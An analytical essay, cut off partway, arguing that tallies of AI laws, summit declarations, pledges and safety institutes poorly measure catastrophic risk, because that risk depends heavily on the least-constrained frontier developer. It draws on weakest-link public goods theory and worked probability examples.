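# Why counts of AI policy adoption mislead when risk depends on the least-constrained developer

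## What counts of AI laws, pledges and institutes measure

AI governance covers the laws, international agreements, company commitments and public bodies through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Writers often report its progress by counting the countries that signed a declaration, the laws that parliaments passed or the governments that opened a safety institute. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, by the Washington research group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists among the key developments of 2024 that forty-one countries endorsed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. An adoption count like this one is the number of countries or firms that have adopted a policy, or of laws passed, with each counted as one.

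One argument against using adoption counts to measure safety is that some of the worst harms AI might cause need only one source. If a developer able to cause such a harm works outside the rules, the danger from that developer remains however many others comply. The count can therefore rise for years while the chance of a catastrophe hardly falls. Whether this argument holds depends on how the risks from different developers combine, whom the rules reach, and what exactly the counts include.

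Catastrophic risk is the chance that misuse of AI or loss of control over it causes harm that societies could not easily recover from. Nine governments and nine companies expressed concern about both dangers in November 2026 in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available from the Dutch government. They singled out dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of increasingly autonomous models.

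A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The danger threshold is the capability level above which a model could cause or enable a given catastrophe. A constraint is a rule or commitment that changes what a developer does, so a signed pledge is not necessarily a constraint. The least-constrained developer is the one that rules and commitments limit least, among those able to cause a given catastrophe. It could be a company, a state laboratory or the publisher of an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter.

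### How Stanford counts laws

Tallies of AI policy usually cover laws, signatures on summit declarations, company pledges and safety institutes. The best-documented is the count of laws in the AI Index, a yearly volume of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 AI-related laws passed by the United States between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20 group of large economies, and 17 by South Korea, which came second. The countries in the report's chart passed 96 laws in total, so those two account for more than two in five. US states, counted separately, passed 150 laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

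Stanford HAI built the G20 figure with Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation. An automated browser searches a fixed list of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language. Google's language model Gemini then judges whether each text is AI-relevant legislation and classifies it as a statute, regulation, strategy or executive order. Texts below a set level of relevance are excluded. In a second pass, the model records each law's number, to prevent double counting, along with the sectors it affects and its objectives, including safety and the promotion of innovation. AI Index staff check the final list by hand.

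The rule for state laws is cruder. A law counts if the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in the version that passed, and Stanford HAI also adds AI-related laws from a commercial tracker, even if they lack the phrase.

These rules leave out a lot. Most bills fail and so are not counted. In 2024, members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills and passed four, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A large bill with many AI provisions counts only once. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the series, makes the same point. The chart has no bar for the European Union, although the EU is a G20 member in its own right. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to make disclosures and, where a model poses systemic risk, to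 assess and mitigate that risk. Italy's count includes a national law that complements the AI Act, but the Act itself is not counted.

Stanford HAI warns in its 2026 edition that volume is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can carry more weight in enforcement than dozens of narrow ones.

China is the clearest example of the chart's limits. The chart puts it at 1, level with India, Canada and Argentina and behind Brazil's 3. But Chinese regulators do much of their work through administrative measures, binding rules that an agency issues without a vote in the legislature. In March 2025 they made it compulsory to label AI-generated content. Stanford HAI includes the labelling rules in its timeline of the year's main events, a few pages before the chart, but the chart counts only bills that legislatures passed into law. A reader who took the chart as a ranking of how strictly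 countries regulate AI would put China at the bottom, at one twenty-fifth of the United States' level.

The United States also regulates through its agencies, and Stanford HAI keeps a separate count of federal regulations that mention AI. It counted 59 for 2024 and 58 for 2025, a drop of only one, even though federal policy reversed between those years. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models, and told agencies to drop actions taken under it. The regulations that the 2026 edition describes for 2025 include the revoking order and an export-control rule that the administration rescinded in May of that year.

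### A total that changed with the method

The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported 40 new AI laws worldwide in 2024, and the 2026 edition reports 11 for 2025. These figures do not show that the number of new laws fell by almost three-quarters in a year.

Part of the difference arises because the older count covered 116 geographic areas and the newer one covers only the G20. The newer count leaves out Belgium and Portugal, for example, which passed five laws each in 2024. In the older edition's chart, the named G20 countries passed 19 laws that year, and countries too small to appear in the chart account for at most four more. Limiting the older count to the G20 therefore reduces it from 40 to between 19 and 23, which is still about twice the newer count of 11.

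The rest must come from the change in how laws are identified, from fewer laws being passed that year, or from both, and no one can separate these effects using the published totals. Under the older rule, a law counted if the words "artificial intelligence" appeared anywhere in its text. One law in the French count was about the audiovisual regulator, and it qualified because a 2024 amendment let the regulator use AI to detect online piracy. The newer method searches for more terms, then discards whatever a language model rates as irrelevant. Stanford HAI says in a footnote that its numbers may differ from the previous year's because the method has changed.

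The cumulative totals show how much the counts differ. A cumulative total should stay level or rise when another year is added, unless a country repeals its laws.

| Country | Laws 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
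| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Counts fell for five of the nine countries. Russia dropped from joint second in the world to far down the list, probably because many of its laws mentioned AI only in passing, though Stanford HAI does not explain changes for individual countries. The increases are also partly due to the method. South Korea, Japan, France and Germany together gained 12 laws, one more than the whole G20 passed in 2025, so the wider search must have found older statutes that the keyword rule had missed. Counts from different editions are therefore not comparable, and any figure quoted from this series needs its edition stated.

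### What a single unit contains

Even if the counting method were fixed and perfect, each law would still add one to the count regardless of its content. Three 2025 laws that Stanford HAI summarises are examples.

The Take It Down Act, a US federal statute, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Although it carries criminal penalties, it governs the people who spread images and the platforms that host them, and does not regulate the training of powerful models.

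Japan's act on AI research, development and use is meant to promote the technology, and it mostly organises the government's work on AI. It gives responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions and businesses, requires a national AI plan, and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

California's SB 53 requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It is the only one of the three laws that bears directly on catastrophic risk. It is also the only one that adds nothing to its country's score in the G20 chart, because a state passed it. It appears instead as one of California's 20 laws for the year, which are part of the 150.

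Stanford HAI does not publish how many of the counted laws address catastrophe, but its two latest editions describe nine national laws in some detail, which gives a rough idea. Five are from 2024: an Austrian service centre for AI in media and telecommunications, a Belgian advisory committee, the French law that reaches AI by way of online piracy, a Latvian rule on AI in political advertising and a Russian framework for sharing anonymised personal data. The 2026 edition adds the Take It Down Act, the Japanese act, Italy's national framework and South Korea's framework act. Of the nine, only South Korea's partly addresses catastrophe. Alongside its support for industry, it places safety duties on systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

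Only one in nine of the selected laws addresses safety, and only in part. The compilers chose these laws to show a range of subjects, so the fraction doesn't estimate the share among all the counted laws. The software behind the 2026 count already records each law's objectives, which would allow a better estimate. Listing the laws with a safety objective in a separate column would be more informative than the total.

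Few of the state laws that Stanford HAI describes resemble SB 53. Others deal with chatbots that pose as companions or therapists, discrimination in hiring and housing, or labels on synthetic media. Some are hardly about AI. A 2024 Massachusetts act, for example, provides for borrowing $1.26 billion for government computing, with $25 million of it set aside for AI and machine learning. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computing resources, including AI tools, so a count meant to measure constraint on developers should probably subtract it.

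### Signatures

The same problem is worse for counts of signatures, because the text that people sign changes each time. Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits, each of which produced a declaration.

| Summit declaration | Date | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed |
| Seoul | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | signed | did not sign |
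| Paris (AI Action Summit) | February 2025 | about 60 countries | refused | signed |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | signed | signed |

The United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit, also refused to sign in Paris. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU joined a broader ministerial statement, so that summit has two totals, depending on the document.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi the number of signatories more than tripled, from 28 to 91, but the subject also changed. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that the New Delhi text sets out voluntary principles under seven pillars. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives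 examples, including human capital, wider access, and trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. These are reasonable things to agree on, but the additional signatures cannot count as a threefold advance on a warning about catastrophe.

Even the figure of 91 varied between reports. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations in what it called a nonbinding agreement. India's IT minister broke that down into 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave the total as 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU that same week. These counts are compatible, since the three additions bring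 the number of countries to 89 and the remaining difference is one organisation, but a hurried journalist could take 88 and 91 for two different events, or for growth in support.

Two later texts make stronger demands but have far fewer signatories. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for states to consider an international body to verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join. The United Kingdom, France and Japan did sign the Paris declaration on safety and security that November, along with six other governments and nine companies. That declaration has little in common with the one from the 2025 Paris summit.

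More demanding texts seem to attract fewer signatures, as one would expect if countries give up little by signing an undemanding one. But six texts are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. For example, a summit host with a hundred delegations present will collect more names than a group of like-minded leaders. A list of signatories also doesn't show which of the absent countries matter or how much frontier capability the signatories hold between them.

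Counts of company pledges have the same weakness, though they involve fewer signatories. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when they appeared at the Seoul summit. Nine signed in Paris in November 2026, including OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, and each counts as one signatory. The text they accepted commits developers to support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. It commits them more definitely to building in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

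### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. At the end of 2026 there are eleven or twelve, depending on what counts as one.

The international network of institutes has ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, adds India, which has an institute but does not belong to the network. That makes eleven, which matches the count of ten countries besides Britain in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*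 (2026). Germany's institute would be the twelfth. The German government decided in June 2026 to create it and announced its establishment at the end of August, but for now it is a virtual body that draws on staff from two existing agencies (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

Stanford HAI's 2025 edition named Italy among the governments that had pledged institutes at Seoul in 2024, but Italy appears on none of the 2026 lists. Counting pledges instead of working institutes would therefore add Italy to the total.

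The British institute, by most accounts the strongest, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and other organisations use its testing tools. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. If its staff find something dangerous, they cannot necessarily require the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. Because of this dependence, Wählisch argues, an institute that criticises a developer too harshly may lose access to its next model. The German institute will, by design, have no regulatory role. Supporters of that choice argue that developers will cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them, and they may well be right. Still, an institute does not itself meet the definition of a constraint, and at most provides information that somebody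 else might use to impose one.

The purposes of institutes can change while their number stays the same. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission weighted towards national security and American competitiveness. The network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its title, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, while its membership stayed at ten. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members presented the new name as a reflection of long-term priorities.

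### What the counts are good for

The counts are still useful. They are easy to compile and check, and they allow comparison across places and years as long as the method stays the same. The series for American states passes a simple consistency check. The 2025 edition gave California 42 laws through 2024, and the 2026 edition gives it 20 for 2025 and 62 in all. Texas goes from 5 to 17 with 12 new laws, and New York from 8 to 18 with 10. So unlike the drop from 40 to 11, the rise from 131 state laws in 2024 to 150 in 2025 is a real change in the number of laws.

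Such a rise shows political attention, since legislators have limited time and a state that passes a dozen bills on a subject has spent some of it there. Other tallies also reflect this attention. Mentions of AI in the proceedings of 75 national legislatures grew from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI similarly treats its map of national AI strategies as a record of policy intent, because the data cover what governments published and don't measure how well they carried it out.

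Attention can also lead to action, though slowly. Pralle and colleagues trace Germany's decision in June 2026 to set up an institute back to a statement of intent that the country signed in Seoul in May 2024, in which governments promised to support such institutes and link them together. Counting the signatures at the time would have given early notice of a German institute but no information about its powers, which the German government had still not fully settled in autumn 2026.

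## How separate precautions combine into one risk

An adoption count gives every adopter the same weight, which is right only if each new adopter lowers the risk by about the same amount. Whether that happens depends on how separate developers' precautions combine into the risk everyone faces. Economists met the same problem with public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a community, including people who did nothing to provide them. They traditionally assumed that a community receives the sum of its members' contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the sum is only one possibility and worked out two others, in which the community receives only the smallest contribution or only the largest.

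### Sum, minimum and maximum

*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a low-lying island that a ring of dikes protects from the sea. Each citizen decides privately how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks. If one citizen builds a dike three metres high and a neighbour builds one that is one metre high, both have one metre of protection. The amount of the public good therefore equals the smallest contribution, which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule. A weakest-link risk is one whose level depends only on the actor that takes the least precaution.

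Under the best-shot rule, the amount of a public good equals the largest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of research in which the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough for everyone and the smaller efforts are redundant.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian's paper on computer systems that many people maintain, illustrates all three rules with the defence of a walled city. The strength of the wall may depend on the sum of all the builders' efforts. If the wall varies in height, the chance of a successful defence may depend on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

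An adoption count is the simplest form of the sum rule. Each developer scores 1 if it has adopted the policy and 0 if it has not, and the count adds up the scores. With ten developers, the count rises by one with each adoption. The minimum of the scores stays at 0 until the tenth developer adopts, when it becomes 1. The maximum reaches 1 with the first adoption and stays there. Nine adoptions out of ten could therefore provide most of the possible protection if the sum rule applies, none if the minimum does, or all of it if the maximum does, with eight of the nine making no difference.

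### Weaker links

Strict minimums and maximums are uncommon among the problems that countries face together, as Arce and Sandler point out. Even on a round island some citizens live on higher ground, so a stronger dike in one place can do some good while a weak one stands elsewhere. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and one formula covers the whole range. Let x₁ to xₙ be the precautions of n developers, measured on a common scale, and let X be the protection that results:

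X = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) / n]^(1/r)

The formula raises each precaution to the power r, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/r. The number r, which can take any value except 0, controls how far strong precautions make up for weak ones. At r = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes just as the sum does when the number of developers is fixed. X tends to the weakest precaution as r falls without limit, and to the strongest as r rises without limit. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) analyses a more general version that allows each contributor its own weight, and setting every weight to 1/n gives the formula above.

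Take ten developers, nine with precautions of 10 and one with precautions of 1.

| Value of r | Resulting protection X |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 9.1 |
| −1 | 5.3 |
| −2 | 3.0 |
| −5 | 1.6 |
| −20 | 1.1 |
| falling without limit (minimum) | 1.0 |

At r = −1, the lax developer already lowers the group's protection, X, to about half the level of the other nine. Improving that developer's precautions also helps far more than improving anyone else's. Raising them from 1 to 2 increases X from 5.3 to 7.1, while raising one careful developer's from 10 to 11 increases X by less than 0.03.

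Arce and Sandler call goods like this "weaker-link." The smallest contribution has the most influence on the result, the second smallest has the next most, and so on. In the formula, this covers every r below 1. Their examples include eradicating pests, protecting a computer network against viruses, and stopping the smuggling of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. When r is above 1, the largest contribution has the most influence, and they call these goods "better-shot."

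When r is negative, Cornes and Hartley set X to zero if any contribution is zero, because X approaches zero as that contribution shrinks to zero. One developer that takes no precautions therefore reduces the group's protection to zero, even when r is −1, which is far from the strict minimum.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, describes the middle ground another way. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank a weight. If all the weights are 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the weakest link. Weights that shrink gradually up the ranking give the cases in between.

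### Independent hazards

These formulas deal with amounts of protection. Catastrophic risk is a probability, though, and probabilities from several sources combine in their own way. Suppose that each developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, p₁ for one, p₂ for the next and so on, and that these hazards are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The year passes safely only if every developer avoids a catastrophe. To find the chance of that, multiply together each developer's chance of avoiding one. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is what remains:

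P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the individual risks are small, P is slightly below their sum. Independent hazards therefore behave much more like Hirshleifer's sum than like his minimum, and each developer's precautions matter in proportion to the risk it carries. For such hazards, the claim that AI safety is only as good as the least careful developer is too strong. A weaker claim still holds, as the two worked cases below show. Their percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

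In Case 1, ten developers each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe per year. The chance that all ten avoid a catastrophe is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6%. Nine of them then adopt a rule that cuts each one's annual risk to 0.1%. The chance that all nine avoid a catastrophe is now 0.991, and multiplying by the holdout's 0.99 gives 0.981, so the total risk falls to 1.9%.

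In Case 2, nine developers each carry a risk of only 0.2% and the tenth carries 8%. The chance of a safe year is 0.982 for the nine together times 0.92 for the tenth, or 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6%, the same as before. When the same nine adopt the same rule, their individual risks fall to 0.02% and their joint chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises to 0.998. The tenth's chance is still 0.92, so the combined chance is 0.918 and the total risk falls only to 8.2%.

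| Who adopts the rule | Case 1: ten developers at 1% | Case 2: nine at 0.2%, the tenth at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All but the tenth (count: 9) | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Only the tenth (count: 1) | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| All ten (count: 10) | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Both cases start at the same level of risk and end at the same level, and the rule works equally well for every developer that adopts it. When nine of the ten developers have adopted it, the adoption rate is 90% in both cases, but the risk has fallen by 80% in Case 1 and by 15% in Case 2. In Case 2, adoption by the tenth developer alone would have reduced the risk far more than adoption by the other nine combined.

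The two cases differ in how much of the original risk the adopters carried. The proportional fall in total risk is roughly the adopters' share of the risk multiplied by the proportion by which the rule cuts it. In Case 1 the adopters carried 90% of the risk and the rule removed 90% of that, which gives 81%. In Case 2 they carried 1.8 percentage points out of 9.8, or 18%, which gives 17%. This approximation is close to the exact figures because the individual risks are small. A 90% adoption rate is informative when risk is spread evenly, because the adopters' share of developers then equals their share of the risk, but it misleads when the holdout carries most of the risk.

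The gap widens over a decade. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 63% in either case without the rule. With nine adopters, it would be 17% in Case 1 and 57% in Case 2.

Risk also grows with the number of developers. Ten more entrants at 1% each would raise the yearly total in Case 1 from 9.6% to 18.2% if nobody adopted anything. An adoption count leaves out developers who have joined the field without adopting, so it should at least be reported alongside the total number of developers. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, and the chance that somebody does so grows with their number.

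### When the minimum is nearly strict

The formula assumes that the hazards are independent, which is doubtful. Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and use similar training methods, so a flaw in a common method could show up at several of them at once. But however the hazards are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of them all.

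For Case 2 these limits are tight. The total lies between 8% and 9.8% before the rule and between 8% and 8.2% after it, so nine adoptions achieve little regardless of how the hazards are connected. The result in Case 1 is much less certain, because the total could be anywhere from 1% to 10% before the rule and from 1% to 1.9% after it. If the hazards were perfectly linked, so that every failure at a safer developer came with a failure at a riskier one, the total would be 1% both before and after nine developers adopted the rule. This is the strict weakest-link rule, under which total risk equals the risk of the least careful developer. Unlike the bad result in Case 2, the good result in Case 1 therefore depends on the hazards not being closely linked.

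Misuse can also bring overall protection close to the level of the least protective developer. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, mention protection against aircraft hijacking as a weakest-link problem. Hijackers can choose their airport, and a person who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can similarly try one developer's model after another until one helps.

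Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a capable attacker of this kind appears. If one of the ten developers has no safeguards, the yearly risk is 5%, even if the other nine have perfect safeguards. The risk depends this completely on the weakest developer only if that developer is very lax. If every developer's safeguards fail against half of such attackers, independently of one another, an attacker who tries all ten almost always succeeds. If nine of them then cut their failure rate from 50% to 5%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 68%, and the yearly risk falls from 5% to 3.4%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is only about a third, even though nine of the ten developers cut their failure rates tenfold.

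The risk of accidents that arise separately inside each developer depends more on the sum of all developers' precautions, while the risk of misuse by people who can choose among developers depends more on the weakest precautions. The distinction is imperfect because one developer's accident could also depend on what another has released. In some models of a race to build a very powerful system, neither pattern applies because only the winner's caution matters.

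### Whether people raise the minimum by themselves

Hirshleifer's theory also gives a reason to expect few holdouts when the weakest link matters. Under the sum rule, people can leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, but under the weakest-link rule nobody else's effort can replace their own. Free riding should therefore be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, where one contributor is enough. If this carried over to AI, it would be in developers' and states' own interest to match each other's precautions, and a growing count of adopters might mean the remaining holdouts would soon follow.

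The theory is less reassuring about the level at which people match. Cornes and Hartley show that, under the weakest-link rule, any common level of contribution up to the one the least eager member would choose can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own contribution alone. Even zero can be an equilibrium, because one member's effort is wasted if everyone else does nothing. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the ceiling under the weakest-link rule, whereas under the sum rule the participant with the highest ratio sets the level and the others free-ride. When participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of taking care.

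Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), in which people played contribution games under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when players moved in turn, but players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they submitted sealed bids at the same time. Varian's analysis suggests why the order of play matters. Under the weakest-link rule, a player who moves first knows that the other will match any contribution up to a point, so the first player no longer risks being left alone with a high contribution.

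But the groups in that experiment were pairs. Cartwright and colleagues report that cooperation also held up fairly well in games with three players, but that in larger groups contributions typically fell quickly to the minimum. The payoffs in the standard game show why. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and receives 0.6, plus 0.2 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 0.1 times their own number. If everyone picks 7, each player gets 1.3. A player who picks 1 always gets 0.7, but anyone who picked 7 then gets only 0.1.

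Suppose that each of the others will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then earns more on average than picking 1 only if the chance that all of them pick 7 is above one half. With one other player, a player needs to be slightly more than 50% confident in that person. With three others, the player needs to be about 79% confident in each of them, and with nine others about 93%. The required confidence rises with group size even though the benefit of full cooperation is the same in all three groups.

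Cartwright and colleagues tried to solve this in groups of four by having one player choose publicly before the rest. Results improved overall but remained poor in most groups despite the leaders' efforts. The researchers attributed this mainly to the leaders, not the followers. A careful first mover may therefore make others more likely to adopt a policy, but its example alone does not ensure that they will.

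The experiment by Carlsson and colleagues is closer to the situation in AI because it adds uncertainty about how much precaution is enough. They recruited 580 university students in Vienna and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributing cost 10 cents for each of the first ten tokens and 50 cents for each of the rest, and every contributed token paid 5 cents to each of the ten members. If the group missed a target, each member lost €15. The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the target, while the sum rule required the group's total to reach a target ten times as large, so members who contributed more could make up for those who contributed less.

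Some groups knew the exact target, which was 150 tokens in total, or 15 per student. Others knew only that it fell within a range. Before the decisive round, each student sent the group a non-binding pledge and a proposal for what the group should contribute.

| Target | Average chance of reaching it, weakest link | Average chance of reaching it, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Known (15 each, or 150 in total) | 90% | 60% |
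| Narrow range (14–16, or 140–160) | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range (10–20, or 100–200) | 15% | 50% |

When the target was known, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. The weakest-link groups did much worse once the target was uncertain, while the differences among the sum groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The average contribution was about the same in weakest-link groups that knew the target and in those that did not, although the groups that knew were six times as likely to succeed. The average did not reveal the difference because it came from a handful of people. When the target was known, 99% of students contributed at least 15 tokens and nobody gave fewer than 10. When it was uncertain over the wide range, 5% gave nothing and 17% gave fewer than 15. If the people who give nothing are scattered at random, the chance that a group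 of ten contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, by the same formula as for independent hazards. In the experiment, four of the ten groups were certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible target.

Pledges did help, which counts in favour of the signatures and declarations in many tallies. In the weakest-link groups with a known target, success rose from 30% in a first round without pledges to 90% with them. When the target was uncertain over the wide range, it rose only from 2% to 15%. Governments and developers are closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows how much testing or security is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Also, all ten members of each laboratory group pledged and saw each other's pledges, whereas summit declarations often lack the signature of the least-constrained party.

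The experiments were small, with ten groups in each version except one, which had eight. The results for the sum rule also conflict with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which uncertainty over a wide range cut the success rate from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their students mostly kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to learn what others would do. The students also faced identical costs and gained nothing when others failed, whereas frontier developers differ in size and compete for customers, and some may gain from holding out. If anything, these differences make a low contributor more likely than in the laboratory.

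In Varian's model, strict liability, which makes one party pay for the damage however careful it was, does not generally produce enough care under the weakest-link rule. Every party's effort is necessary, but a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any. A standard of due care, under which only those who fall short of it owe payment, does work in the model. It also solves the problem of parties matching each other at too low a level, because it gives them all the same target, but only if it binds every party.

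### Which rule fits which part of AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different parts of AI safety follow different rules. It treats the development of shared standards for assessing safety as a matter of combined effort, like the sum. Its example of the weakest link is basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. Its example of the best shot is research breakthroughs, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended. This division is a sensible starting point, but each part needs some qualification.

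Writing standards looks like combined effort, because many laboratories and governments can contribute tests and data, and one can often fill a gap that another leaves. Applying standards is at least a weaker-link problem, because developers can move to places with lighter rules. Blomquist and colleagues give this "regulatory flight" as their reason for wanting broad participation. Under the sum rule, a country that stays out would subtract only its own contribution, but a country that attracts developers away from stricter places also undoes some of what the others have contributed.

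Their own comparison, the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, has the same two sides. The damage depends on the total amount released, because a tonne does the same harm whichever country emits it. But Arce and Sandler class the effort to stop the smuggling of those chemicals as weaker-link, because smugglers look for the most poorly guarded border. A country can therefore face both an additive problem and a weaker-link problem under a single treaty.

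The weakest-link assignment holds up best, provided it covers the right group. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI with infectious disease, which calls for surveillance everywhere because an outbreak can begin anywhere. The comparison works well for harm from AI systems already in use, which can also happen anywhere. It works less well for catastrophes that only a model above the danger threshold could cause, since few places have a developer able to train one. The paper acknowledges that most risks may originate from a handful of countries while the consequences reach everyone. For these catastrophes, the minimum that matters is the lowest level of precaution among the developers capable of causing them. A country with no such developer could adopt excellent rules for training frontier models, and add one to the count, without changing that minimum. Its rules might still matter later, if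 a developer moved there.

Even within the right group, "weakest link" is usually a loose description. If the hazards are mostly independent, the second most dangerous developer still adds to the total risk, and it becomes the main problem once a government makes the most dangerous one safe. The measure of progress is then the risk that remains across all developers. A strict minimum, in which only the worst matters, is appropriate when attackers can move freely between models or when a single state outside a treaty can undo the work of its members.

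Research breakthroughs fit the best-shot rule at the moment of discovery, though "better-shot" may be more accurate. Arce and Sandler give the example of the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, where the second-best effort also brought benefits. Two methods for checking a model's behaviour would probably also be better than one. But a discovery protects people only when developers use it, and Blomquist and colleagues give two reasons why they might not. Leading AI powers may be reluctant to share advances that they think give them a strategic advantage. Much safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing a better way to understand a model's inner workings could help a rival build a stronger one.

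One laboratory can discover a safety technique, but its effect on total risk depends on which developers use it. Suppose a laboratory gives away a technique that cuts a developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe tenfold, and nine of the ten capable developers adopt it. As in Cases 1 and 2, total risk falls by about four-fifths if all ten developers originally posed equal risk, but by only about a seventh if the one that declined posed most of the risk.

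## What makes a developer the least constrained

When nine out of ten developers adopt a policy, it can reduce risk a great deal or very little, depending on which developer is left out. A list of signatories is not enough to identify the least-constrained developer. Mistral, a French company, signed both the main international commitments on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for advanced models. But in July 2026 a panel of experts ranked it last of nine companies for safety practice, behind three Chinese companies that had signed fewer such documents.

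### Law, signatures, caution and security

The least-constrained developer is the one with the weakest limits relevant to a given catastrophe, so strict copyright rules don't matter when the danger is a biological weapon. People often use one of four simpler descriptions instead, and each can point to a different company.

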